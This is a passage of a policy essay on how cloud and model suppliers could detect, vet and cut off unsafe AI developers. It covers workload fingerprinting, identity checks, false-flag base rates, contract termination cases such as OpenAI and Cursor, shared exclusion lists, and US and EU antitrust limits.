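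For the few customers left, the cloud company can look at how the chips behave. In a large training run, the chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchange data with one another in regular patterns and communicate little with the outside world. A public chatbot constantly receives questions and sends answers over the internet, and its workload normally rises and falls with the number of users. Six cloud companies interviewed by Heim and colleagues said they often collect this kind of information already, to make their services run better.

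Researchers trained programs on records from more than 3,000 AI jobs on a university cluster, and these programs identified with 95 percent accuracy which of ten model designs was running. Identifying workloads in commercial data centers would be harder. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and real customers are much less uniform. Heim and colleagues also think that a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggest asking customers to declare what they are running, checking the declaration automatically and following up when the result is unclear.

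A customer can try to hide a training run by changing its traffic patterns, although this would probably slow the run down. If it instead splits the run among several suppliers, each supplier can still notice a cluster computing at a rate that few customers other than frontier developers need, even if the total computation at that supplier never reaches the threshold.

The distinction between training and serving a model has probably become less clear since 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model produces large numbers of answers and developers adjust it according to how well the answers score. This combines serving with training, so a supplier relying on the old patterns could misclassify the workload.

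### What usage records leave out

Even perfect workload recognition wouldn't show whether a developer is safe. Two companies could rent identical clusters for 90 days to train their models and receive the same bill. One might then spend a month testing whether its model could help someone build a weapon, and give only a few employees access to the weights, while the other releases its model the next morning. The testing would use some compute, but from the outside, running a model on test questions looks much like running it for any other purpose.

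Suppliers mostly have to ask customers for information about safety. Allison and Triolo expected that under the 2024 rule, cloud companies would rely on customers to describe their own security breaches and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Suppliers also wanted to rely on customers' word. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a trade group for companies that run the internet's infrastructure, argued that a customer's certification about its AI model should satisfy the reporting duty. A careless developer can sign a certification as easily as a careful one. It still has some value, because if it turns out to be false, the supplier can act on a specific misstatement without having to argue about what good practice is.

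### Identity checks at model developers

Model developers have started asking for more than the email address and credit card that PIRG's testers needed in 2025. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company is introducing checks for "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities. Individuals show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them or train models on them.

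OpenAI checks businesses more closely. According to *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may compare a company's details with official registration or tax records, ask about the company's activities or intended use, and carry out "compliance or risk screening". One person can verify only one account or organization, which makes it harder for someone to vouch for many accounts.

Anthropic offers customers that fail several attempts and then a form for contacting its staff. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a result and that it won't give further details about a decision, so a company turned down by the risk screening may never learn what the risk was. Some OpenAI customers may be able to retry or appeal. Those that fail keep whatever access they already had, so they usually miss out only on something new.

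OpenAI requires more for its most sensitive tools. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program gives vetted security researchers capabilities that ordinary accounts don't have. The program follows the principle, stated in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), that access should grow with "trust, validation, and safeguards". Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals have to pass a government ID check and that those who don't meet the new login requirement return to standard access. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, existing individual members had until October 1, 2026 to start using a hardware security key, a small physical device that protects an account against stolen passwords. Organizations apply separately, using an OpenAI intake form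 that includes a question about how they plan to use the access.

These checks are mainly meant to prevent misuse and meet legal obligations. In their general verification instructions, neither company asks how a customer tests or secures the AI it builds. The hardware key is a partial exception, because OpenAI requires a security practice for access and can confirm it directly. But the key protects the account and is little evidence of whether the account's owner is a careful developer.

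### When most flags are wrong

Even a good test for unsafe developers could be wrong about most of the customers it flags if unsafe developers are rare. The figures in this table are illustrative, and no supplier is known to have a test this accurate. In the first two rows, the test catches 95 percent of unsafe customers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others.

| Customers checked | Unsafe customers | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
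|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 customers of all sizes | 100 | 95 | About 1,000 | About 9% |
| 500 very large compute customers | 10 | 9.5 | About 0.5 | About 95% |
| The same 500, if the check wrongly flags 5% | 10 | 9.5 | 24.5 | About 28% |

Of the million customers, 999,900 are safe. Wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of them produces about 1,000 false positives, compared with 95 correct flags. Of the 500 large customers, 490 are safe, so the same error rate produces an average of about 0.5 false positives each time the supplier checks the whole group.

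Flags are more reliable in the small group of very large customers because 1 in 50 of them is unsafe, compared with 1 in 10,000 in the large group. If only 1 in 10,000 of the very large customers were unsafe, flags on them would be just as unreliable. So a high compute threshold makes flags more reliable only if unsafe developers are more common above it. Nobody has measured whether they are, but it is plausible under Egan and Heim's definition of the problem, which concerns frontier models. A customer with a few dozen chips can't train one, however careless it is.

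Egan and Heim also expect few borderline cases. Most customers use either far less compute than a frontier model needs or far more, so a threshold between the two groups should separate them fairly cleanly. It would miss small, specialized models that could still be dangerous. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some of these already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and would leave such models to other safeguards.

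The bottom row shows the risk of relying too heavily on the threshold. A false-flag rate of only 5 percent would make most flags wrong, even among the largest customers.

Suppliers should therefore keep the checks on ordinary customers simple and save judgments about safety for customers above a high threshold. Someone with a blurry ID photo can take another one, but a company wrongly labeled unsafe could lose its business. Even above the threshold, a supplier should question a flagged customer before cutting it off. A supplier can have a person investigate ten flags properly, but it will be tempted to let software decide if there are more than a thousand.

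### Privacy, cost and trust

Privacy objections to identity checks are strongest for model developers. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, warns that some people use chatbots almost as therapists, and that attaching a verified identity to those conversations could do a lot of harm. When Anthropic introduced its identity checks, some Claude users worried about what would happen to their data, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and collects as little as possible. Limiting checks to risky capabilities, such as advanced hacking tools, would do more to answer the objection, since people discussing personal matters like a divorce wouldn't have to verify their identity.

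Egan and Heim say their scheme for cloud companies uses billing information and never requires access to code or data. This mostly protects customers' privacy, but detailed hardware measurements can reveal more than billing information. Heim and colleagues concede that some of these measurements might expose details of a customer's data, so suppliers should use the coarser records first.

Cost was a common complaint about the 2024 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that it would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The upper figure counts every US telecommunications reseller, almost all of which have 500 or fewer employees. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the checks could draw resources away from work that stops attacks. It gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored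 hacking group that used valid accounts and stayed hidden for a long time.

The department offered some relief by letting small American resellers adopt their supplier's identification program and letting companies with good systems for preventing abuse apply for an exemption. Egan and Heim's threshold addresses the cost problem better, because few companies can host a frontier training run and those that can are mostly very large. It wouldn't have worked for the 2024 rule, which needed to cover small accounts because hackers use them.

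Foreign customers, by contrast, worried about handing information to a government that could also order their supplier to cut them off. Some commenters warned that honest AI developers would move to cloud companies outside the United States, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French experts told President Emmanuel Macron that the plan put privacy and trade secrets at risk and could reinforce American dominance.

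Under one proposal, developers would report their training runs to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. An American cloud company would only confirm that its customer had notified the right authority, and wouldn't routinely pass on details of foreign training runs. Allies should find this easier to accept, and the cloud company wouldn't need to know much about its customer's work. But the arrangement would take years to negotiate, and governments would still have to decide what to do about developers from countries that stayed out.

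## Ending one supplier's service by contract

A supplier that has checked a customer and wants to drop it can usually do so without a government's permission, but only if their contract allows it. The usual clauses cover what the customer does with the service, where it is based, who owns it and whether it competes with the supplier. They rarely cover how safely the customer builds its own AI.

### Clauses that let a supplier act alone

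An acceptable-use clause bans particular uses of a service. Microsoft relied on one when it cut off the Israeli military unit. A careless developer may never break such a clause, because these clauses do not normally ban using rented chips to train a powerful model without testing it.

Model developers also forbid customers to use their models to build rival ones. Anthropic's commercial terms contain this ban, according to AI Central, a newsletter about the AI industry. OpenAI accuses xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of breaking OpenAI's terms by distilling OpenAI's models, and says xAI has similar terms. The ban protects the supplier's investment, and it covers rivals that test their models thoroughly as well as reckless ones.

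Regional clauses limit service to countries that the supplier supports. A Chinese company could get around a purely geographic limit by opening a subsidiary in Singapore, so in September 2025 Anthropic extended its limits to ownership. It stopped serving companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the customer operated. Anthropic argued that such owners can face legal pressure to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The rule excludes companies on national security grounds, based on their owners' nationality and regardless of how careful or careless they are about safety.

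A change-of-control clause lets one party end the contract when somebody buys the other. A supplier can then stop serving the customer without showing that the customer did anything wrong.

AWS's broadest clauses let it suspend a customer immediately for cause or end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. The second right would be easier to use against an unsafe developer because AWS wouldn't have to prove anything, but it also leaves a careful developer with very little protection. These standard terms may not apply to the customers that matter most here. OpenAI says it typically relies on custom contracts with a partner the size of SpaceX, and a developer renting tens of thousands of chips can probably negotiate one too.

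### OpenAI and Cursor

The best-documented use of a change-of-control clause began with SpaceX's purchase of Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to pay $60 billion in stock, as Shah and Kalia (2026) reported for Reuters. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, which develops the Grok models, so when the purchase closed on August 14, Anysphere, an OpenAI customer, became part of an OpenAI competitor.

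OpenAI gave notice two weeks later and gave two examples of why it didn't trust SpaceX to keep its terms. After Musk bought Twitter, the company had broken its contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Musk called distillation an industry standard, according to AI Central.

In the Twitter dispute, OpenAI appears to have been the one that lost access. It had been paying about $2 million a year for Twitter's full feed of posts, which it used to train ChatGPT. Musk thought the price too low and ended the arrangement after buying the company, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. OpenAI didn't accuse Cursor itself of anything. It had worked with Cursor for nearly four years and praised its team.

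The contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of control. Neither company has published the contract, but the window was probably 90 days, because the proposed cut-off date, November 12, fell 90 days after the purchase closed. A right that expires encourages a supplier to cancel first and negotiate afterwards. If OpenAI had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it might have lost the right to cancel.

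Cursor would keep the OpenAI models it already had until the cut-off, but OpenAI would not supply future ones. OpenAI singled out Astra, its next model, saying that more capable AI gave the company "a new level of accountability" for how customers used it. This part of the decision is the most closely related to safety, but the concern was that SpaceX might misuse OpenAI's model. OpenAI did not claim that SpaceX tested or secured its own models badly.

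Michael Truell, who led Cursor, replied that OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic and that the companies were talking. In a post quoted in *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (The Indian Express, 2026), he wrote that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business," while Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less."

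Cursor had reason to be relaxed, because it had its own model, Composer 2.5, and had released Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceX's AI unit in July. On the day OpenAI gave notice, Anthropic also promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. The 5 percent figure comes from Cursor, which wanted to play down the damage, and it measures traffic, which may differ from revenue. Still, a supplier acting alone can't do much to a customer whose other suppliers immediately offer more. That would also be true if the supplier ended service because of the customer's poor safety practices.

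According to an OpenAI help page, individual developers could keep using OpenAI's models inside Cursor by using their own API keys, installing Codex as an extension, or connecting through an account with a service such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure. The API keys and outside accounts worked only for chat and agents running locally. They didn't cover autocomplete, cloud agents, automations or the command-line version, because Cursor supplies or selects the models for those features itself.

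Those instructions are also evidence about the company's reason. It would probably not have explained how to add its existing models to Cursor if it thought they were too dangerous to be there.

OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended it on November 12 without setting a new cut-off date. SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build on November 30. On December 2, OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement that gives Grok Build access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model OpenAI had meant to withhold.

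OpenAI said the agreement contained stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that it was also improving its own safeguards. It credited "important technical progress" by both teams, in a post quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The protections are secret, so outsiders can't judge whether they would prevent the violations OpenAI had feared.

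OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic repeats unconfirmed guesses from TechCrunch that OpenAI wants more revenue before it goes public, and that SpaceX wants to protect a product that cost it $60 billion and might like OpenAI as a data center customer.

The contractual reason is the best supported, because OpenAI could point to past violations, one of which Musk had admitted. Competition probably mattered too, as IDC argued. But a purely competitive motive fits poorly with the new agreement, which gives OpenAI's best models to a product that now carries the name of a rival's product. The notice may have been partly a bargaining move. SpaceX regained OpenAI's cooperation without selling Cursor, so a supplier that distrusts a customer's owner can sometimes settle for stricter terms.

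### Anthropic's cut-offs of 2025

In June 2025, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude over OpenAI's expected purchase of the company. Windsurf's chief executive at the time, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic gave less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all the capacity it supplied directly. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partnerships.

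AI Central attributes the restriction to Anthropic's ban on building competing systems. That doesn't fit Kaplan's explanation very well, because he talked about who might soon own Windsurf, not about anything it had built. Anthropic's main reason seems to have been competition, with a shortage of compute second. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf, which had led to the restriction, fell through the following month.

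In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude after discovering that OpenAI staff had used it for internal benchmarking before a major model launch. Anthropic said the staff had violated its terms. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models is standard in the industry and helps improve safety. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

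Anthropic had firmer contractual grounds here than in Windsurf's case because it objected to something the customer itself had done. The two companies were also direct rivals, and Anthropic might have tolerated the same testing by a university. The exception for safety evaluations matters more than the cut-off. If developers couldn't test each other's models, they would lose criticism from people who know how such models fail, and an exclusion meant to protect a product could make AI slightly less safe.

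### A safety clause for rented compute

A cloud company that wanted to stop serving a developer over safety concerns could use a clause that lets it end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. But the developer would not know what to fix, and a large developer might have negotiated the clause out of its contract. A clause written specifically for ending service over safety would be better for both sides.

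Suppose Tarn, the fictional developer, is negotiating a new contract with its cloud company. The contract could require Tarn to hand over its outside auditor's yearly report within 30 days of receiving it. If the auditor found a material departure from Tarn's published safety framework, Tarn would have 60 days to correct it, and the cloud company could block large new training runs in the meantime. The cloud company could end the contract if Tarn missed the deadline, withheld the report or hid a serious incident. If control of Tarn changed, the new owner would have 60 days to adopt Tarn's framework or publish one at least as strict.

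Under this clause, the cloud company would only need to read the auditor's conclusion and check some dates. Tarn could prevent termination by doing what it had already promised.

Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, or $15 billion a year, according to a TechCrunch report that Clubic summarizes. Few suppliers would give up that much revenue over an auditor's finding if they could read the clause another way. The customer would worry about being cut off unfairly. SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic and offers Claude inside Grok Build, but it also competes with Claude through Grok. A supplier in that position could use a vague right to end service over "unsafe" conduct to slow a rival down. This is another reason to tie the clause to a finding by an auditor or regulator that gains nothing from the cut-off.

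### Shared research clusters

Research clusters already set conditions of use that a commercial supplier would find hard to impose. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, runs a cluster for outside researchers. It admits only pre-approved projects focused on machine-learning safety. Anyone who uses the cluster for something else faces "temporary or permanent suspension".

The condition concerns the purpose of the research. Work that improves a model's general capabilities is out of scope, even if it also makes the model safer. A researcher could therefore lose access for a harmless project on making models more accurate, but sloppy security on an approved project would not break the rule. Still, the rule keeps the cluster from contributing much to the capabilities that worry CAIS, and staff can apply it by comparing a project with its approved proposal.

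CAIS rarely needs to exclude anyone outright, because access expires on its own. Researchers normally ask for one or two periods of four months. CAIS holds reviews in early February, June and October, and a project leader who doesn't submit a research update then loses access. A team that wants to continue beyond the agreed period has to apply again, and staff consider what it has produced so far. A single computing job can't run longer than 48 hours unless staff agree. A project leader can initially add up to four collaborators and needs approval to add more.

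Access to the CAIS cluster expires, so researchers have to make the case for continuing, whereas a supplier whose commercial cloud contract continues by default has to find a ground for ending it and defend the decision. A cloud company could use the same approach as CAIS with its very largest customers by approving compute for one big training run at a time. Public programs such as the US National AI Research Resource could do this more easily, since they already allocate time to individual projects.

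### Notice, data and the customer's users

A supplier that has decided to end its service must also choose how much notice to give, and notice periods vary widely even within one company. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). In 2023 it gave three days' notice before shutting down an earlier coding model, also called Codex, which had been free during a long trial. Willison, in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, thought the short notice was reducing people's confidence in OpenAI as a platform to build on. Retiring a product differs from exclusion because every customer loses it at once, but customers have the same work to do.

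| Decision | Notice |
|---|---|
| OpenAI retires GPT-5, 2026 | Six months |
| OpenAI ends Cursor's supply, 2026 | 76 days, then extended |
| AWS leaves a customer for any reason | 30 days |
| Anthropic restricts Windsurf, 2025 | Less than five days, according to Windsurf |
| OpenAI retires its first Codex model, 2023 | Three days |

Long notice helps ordinary customers but could defeat the purpose of excluding an unsafe developer. The customer with 40,000 chips in the earlier example needed most of its 90 days to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations. In the 76 days that Cursor was given, that customer could complete about 8.9 × 10^25 operations, or 89% of the threshold. The supplier would therefore provide most of the compute for another frontier training run after deciding to exclude the developer.

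The supplier can avoid this by setting separate deadlines. It can stop large training runs on the first day and keep serving the developer's finished models for several months, unless those models are the danger. OpenAI's August plan for Cursor was similar, withholding the new model at once and leaving the old ones in place.

Returning data is harder when the customer is an AI developer. A shop that loses its cloud account needs time to copy its sales records, and letting it do so harms nobody. An AI developer's files include its model weights, and if it can download them, it can start again with another supplier, as the Israeli unit apparently did with its recordings. If the supplier refuses, it is withholding the developer's most valuable property because of a private judgment about safety, and a court might well object. The safer course is usually to allow the download but cut off access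 to the chips, unless a regulator has ordered otherwise. The supplier should preserve its own usage records before closing the account, because they may be needed for an investigation or an appeal.

The law offers little help with the transition to a customer whose supplier ends the service. EU rules let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice and move their data and applications within 30 days, and from January 2027 the old provider can't charge for the move. But these rules protect only customers that choose to leave, as The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out. Nobody has ruled on whether they cover access to an AI model.

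The customer's own users are in the weakest position because they depend on a contract they have never seen. Cursor's users at least got an end date, a list of alternatives and a list of features the alternatives didn't cover. Other suppliers should give the same information, and a contract can require the customer to pass it on promptly. The date also has to be reliable. OpenAI extended Cursor's access on the day it was due to end, when careful developers might already have spent time moving to another model. It didn't give a new deadline to those who had waited.

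## Sharing exclusion lists among suppliers

A customer that loses one supplier can usually turn to another, as Cursor and FoloToy could. Suppose ten companies could host a frontier training run, and each has a 90 percent chance of refusing a particular unsafe developer. If they decide separately, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, which leaves the developer about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one willing host.

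With a shared exclusion list, every supplier could learn what one of them had found, but mistakes would also spread. Suppose three suppliers each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing a careful developer. If they decide independently, the chance that all three refuse the developer is 0.05^3, or 1 in 8,000. If all three follow one list with the same error rate, the chance is 1 in 20. Real suppliers' decisions would be less independent than this because they read the same news, but a shared list still needs much better evidence than one supplier's decision does.

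### What AI companies share today

There is no known shared list of unsafe AI developers. AI companies do share information about attacks on their models and about dangerous capabilities, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023.

The Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Information about threats can include "potential threat actors", so one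 member could apparently give the others an actor's name.

Frontier Model Forum members may use shared information for nine purposes, including profiling attackers, testing models and detecting unauthorized access, but not for refusing service. A member that recognized an attacker could presumably still close the account under its own terms, but the forum describes no exclusion list and no duty to cut anyone off. SpaceX and the Chinese developers are outside the agreement, although the forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies, according to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

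The cooperation on distillation comes closer to a joint exclusion effort. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the forum to detect customers who copy their models in breach of their terms and to identify who is responsible, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times in April 2026. Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that US security agencies have since urged developers to share more of this intelligence. The developers are acting on breaches of contract and on commercial and national security concerns. They also warn that copied models may lack safeguards, but they don't select targets by checking how well a company tests its AI. Bloomberg's sources said that even this sharing remained limited because the companies weren't sure what competition law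 allowed.

### How browser makers drop certificate authorities

Browser makers exclude careless companies without a joint ban. When someone visits a website, the site presents a digital certificate to show that the browser has reached the real site. A company called a certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the web address. Each browser maker keeps an admission list of authorities it trusts. Removing an authority can destroy its business, because visitors to its customers' websites then see security warnings.

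Browser makers share evidence about certificate authorities, but each decides separately which ones to trust. They and the authorities set common rules through an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum. Public logs record new certificates, so anyone can check them for mistakes. An authority that breaks a rule has to post an incident report on a public website run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and answer questions from browser staff and outsiders. When deciding whether to remove an authority, browser makers consider how serious its faults are and how it responds to them, rather than applying a fixed limit on violations.

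In January 2017, Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found that Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued certificates without the site owners' permission. Symantec put the number of faulty certificates at 127. Google's engineers said that Symantec had failed to supervise partner companies that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called the claim exaggerated. After months of public argument, Google and Mozilla settled on similar plans to phase out Symantec's old certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. Google's Chrome browser stopped accepting the old certificates in two stages, in April and October 2018. Mozilla postponed its last stage to December because more than 1 percent of the million most popular websites hadn't replaced theirs.

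Entrust lost the browser makers' trust in 2024 over a much smaller technical fault. It had issued about 26,000 certificates without a required link to its policies. The rules gave it five days to revoke them, but it resisted, saying revocation would disrupt its customers. It had also promised to improve after earlier incidents. Google announced in June that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from November, and Mozilla and Apple set slightly different dates. Certificates issued before the cut-off kept working until they expired, so website owners had time to switch.

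Removal has no end date, and a certificate authority that wants to return has to reapply and go through the same public review as a newcomer. It can dispute the evidence before removal, as Symantec did, but it can't appeal to a neutral judge, even though Google runs its own certificate authority and so has a commercial interest in the outcome. Most of the harm from a removal also falls on website owners who did nothing wrong.

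AI suppliers could copy this approach by withdrawing access gradually and sharing evidence while making their own decisions. Sharing evidence would be the hard part, because anyone can inspect a faulty certificate but not a developer's test logs. The audit reports in the FRONTIER Act are the nearest substitute.

### The card networks' list of terminated merchants

A shop accepts card payments through a bank or payment company called an acquirer. Mastercard runs a database, known as MATCH, of merchants that acquirers have dropped for specified reasons. Acquirers must check it before taking on a new merchant. Most acquirers handle several card brands, so a listing can affect much more than Mastercard payments.

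Each entry carries a reason code, such as fraud, money laundering, insolvency or poor data security. The code for excessive chargebacks (payments reversed after a customer disputes them) applies if a merchant's chargebacks exceed 1 percent of its Mastercard sales in a month and total at least $5,000. A furniture shop with 400 sales would meet that test with five chargebacks of $1,000 each. An acquirer that then drops the shop has to list it within five days. The entry also names the principal owners, which makes it harder for them to start again under a new company name.

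Mastercard deletes an entry after five years. Until then, an acquirer may still accept a listed merchant, since Mastercard's rules treat a match as a reason to investigate and don't forbid the business. Many acquirers refuse anyway because they could be left with the losses if the merchant fails, so a list that members only have to consult can work almost like a ban.

The process for correcting entries is poor. Mastercard removes an entry early if the acquirer that made it reports a mistake, or confirms that a merchant listed for poor data security now meets the standard, so the merchant depends on the company that accused it. Merchants often learn that they are listed only when another acquirer turns them down. Similar names can produce false matches, and one reason code covers businesses opened with a stolen identity, so the victim's name can end up in the database. Mastercard doesn't appear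 to publish an error rate.

Reason codes and automatic deletion would suit an AI list well. Numerical tests would be harder to adapt because merchants make millions of sales, while there are few frontier developers and serious incidents are rare.

### What a shared AI list would need

The owner of a shared AI exclusion list should not sell compute or models, or depend on companies that do. Otherwise, suppliers could use the list against competitors. The owner should list a developer only for a specific, dated failure, such as a concealed incident. Before publishing an entry, it should show the developer the evidence and allow time for a reply.

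Five years would be too long for an entry, because a developer could replace its management and several generations of models in that time. One year is more reasonable, and the owner should need fresh evidence to renew it. If Tarn, the fictional developer, had hidden its test model's break-in at another company, its entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Party | Tarn Systems, its subsidiaries and any new company that its beneficial owners control |
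| Ground | Concealment of a serious incident |
| Evidence | Auditor's report and dated internal messages, published without trade secrets |
| Tarn's reply | Admits reporting late; says an engineer misjudged the incident |
| Dates | Listed March 1, 2027; expires March 1, 2028 |
| Early removal | Evidence that the entry was wrong, or an outside review showing that the fault is fixed |
| Effect | Members read the entry and decide for themselves |

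The last row matters most. A list that required every member to refuse Tarn would be harder to escape, and development banks honor one another's decisions to debar corrupt contractors. But private companies that agreed to such a rule would risk violating competition law.

### One company's refusal to deal

A company acting alone is mostly free to choose its customers, as the US Supreme Court recognized in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), but this freedom is limited for monopolists. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfairly shutting out competitors. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains lost after it ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The Court later described that case as near the outer limit of Section 2 liability.

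A cloud company with several strong rivals faces little antitrust risk in refusing a careless developer. A dominant supplier that cut off its own competitor would need a better-documented reason. In 2025 Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called conduct that blocks access to key AI inputs a legitimate subject for inquiry, Godoy reported for Reuters. California will have its own ban on monopolization from 2027, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

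European law also restricts refusals to supply only when the company is dominant. Under the *Bronner* ruling of 1998, a refusal is generally illegal if access is indispensable, the refusal would eliminate competition and the company has no objective justification. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice relaxed the indispensability condition in a case about Google's Android Auto, because Google had built the platform for outside companies to use. Cloud services are also built for outside customers, so a dominant cloud company might face the looser test.

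### Joint refusals in the United States

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which applies to agreements between companies, is much stricter. US courts condemn some agreements automatically (*per se* illegality) and judge others by weighing their actual effects on competition (the "rule of reason").

Circulating a list can be illegal even if nobody has to act on it. In *Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association* (1914), lumber retailers shared reports naming wholesalers that sold directly to consumers. No rule required retailers to boycott those wholesalers, but the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy because a boycott was the reports' obvious purpose. In 1925, the Court let cement makers share the names of customers who abused their contracts or paid late, because the makers hadn't agreed on how to treat those customers. An AI list that protected suppliers against fraud would resemble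 the cement makers' exchange, but a list of developers that the suppliers compete with would look more like the lumber retailers' reports.

A joint refusal to supply can violate antitrust law even when its motive is good. In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), clothing makers refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and ran their own tribunals to decide what was a copy. The US Supreme Court ruled that the boycott would be illegal even if the copying was illegal too. AI developers that jointly refused every company suspected of distillation could face the same objection.

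*Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), reproduced on Justia, shows when a joint arrangement may lawfully exclude someone. Northwest was a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers. In 1978 its members expelled Pacific Stationery without an explanation, notice or a hearing. Northwest said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership, while Pacific said it was expelled because it also ran a wholesale business that competed with the cooperative. Pacific could still buy from Northwest at the same prices but lost its share of the profits, which was about $10,000 that year.

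An appeals court had condemned the expulsion automatically because Pacific got no hearing. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that automatic condemnation wasn't justified unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something competitors needed. Without either, a court should weigh the expulsion's effects. The Supreme Court sent the case back for that analysis without approving the expulsion.

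The Court also held that whether a group offers a fair hearing does not determine whether its boycott or expulsion is legal under antitrust law. An earlier case, *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), had seemed to require a hearing. The exchange had ordered its members to remove their private telephone lines to an outside broker without telling the broker why. The Court explained that the hearing mattered there because Congress had given the exchange some power to regulate itself, but not the power to act unfairly.

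An AI list should still offer notice and a chance to reply, because these procedures prevent mistakes, but suppliers can't rely on them as a legal defense. Pacific could go on buying office supplies, whereas a developer that owns no chips can't train a model without compute. If suppliers that control most of the available compute jointly excluded such a developer, *Northwest* would probably count against them. If Congress authorized a shared list, fair procedure would matter much more, as it did in *Silver*.

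### Joint refusals in Europe

Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements and informal coordination that restrict competition. In a case decided in 2013, three large Slovak banks had agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech currency dealer that competed with them. One of the banks argued that Akcenta had no license to operate in Slovakia. The Court of Justice held that this was irrelevant, because checking licenses was the authorities' job and the banks could have complained to them.

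That ruling is a serious obstacle to a joint ban on developers that lack a license or filing. Suppliers could seek an exception by showing that their agreement brought real benefits to consumers, was indispensable and left enough competition. A joint ban might fail the indispensability test if separate decisions or a complaint to a regulator would have worked.

### Antitrust and AI safety cooperation

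AI companies' recent requests for antitrust relief have mostly concerned slowing their own work, not refusing customers. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a waiver to let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

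Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, who objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the companies didn't need an exemption to talk about safety.

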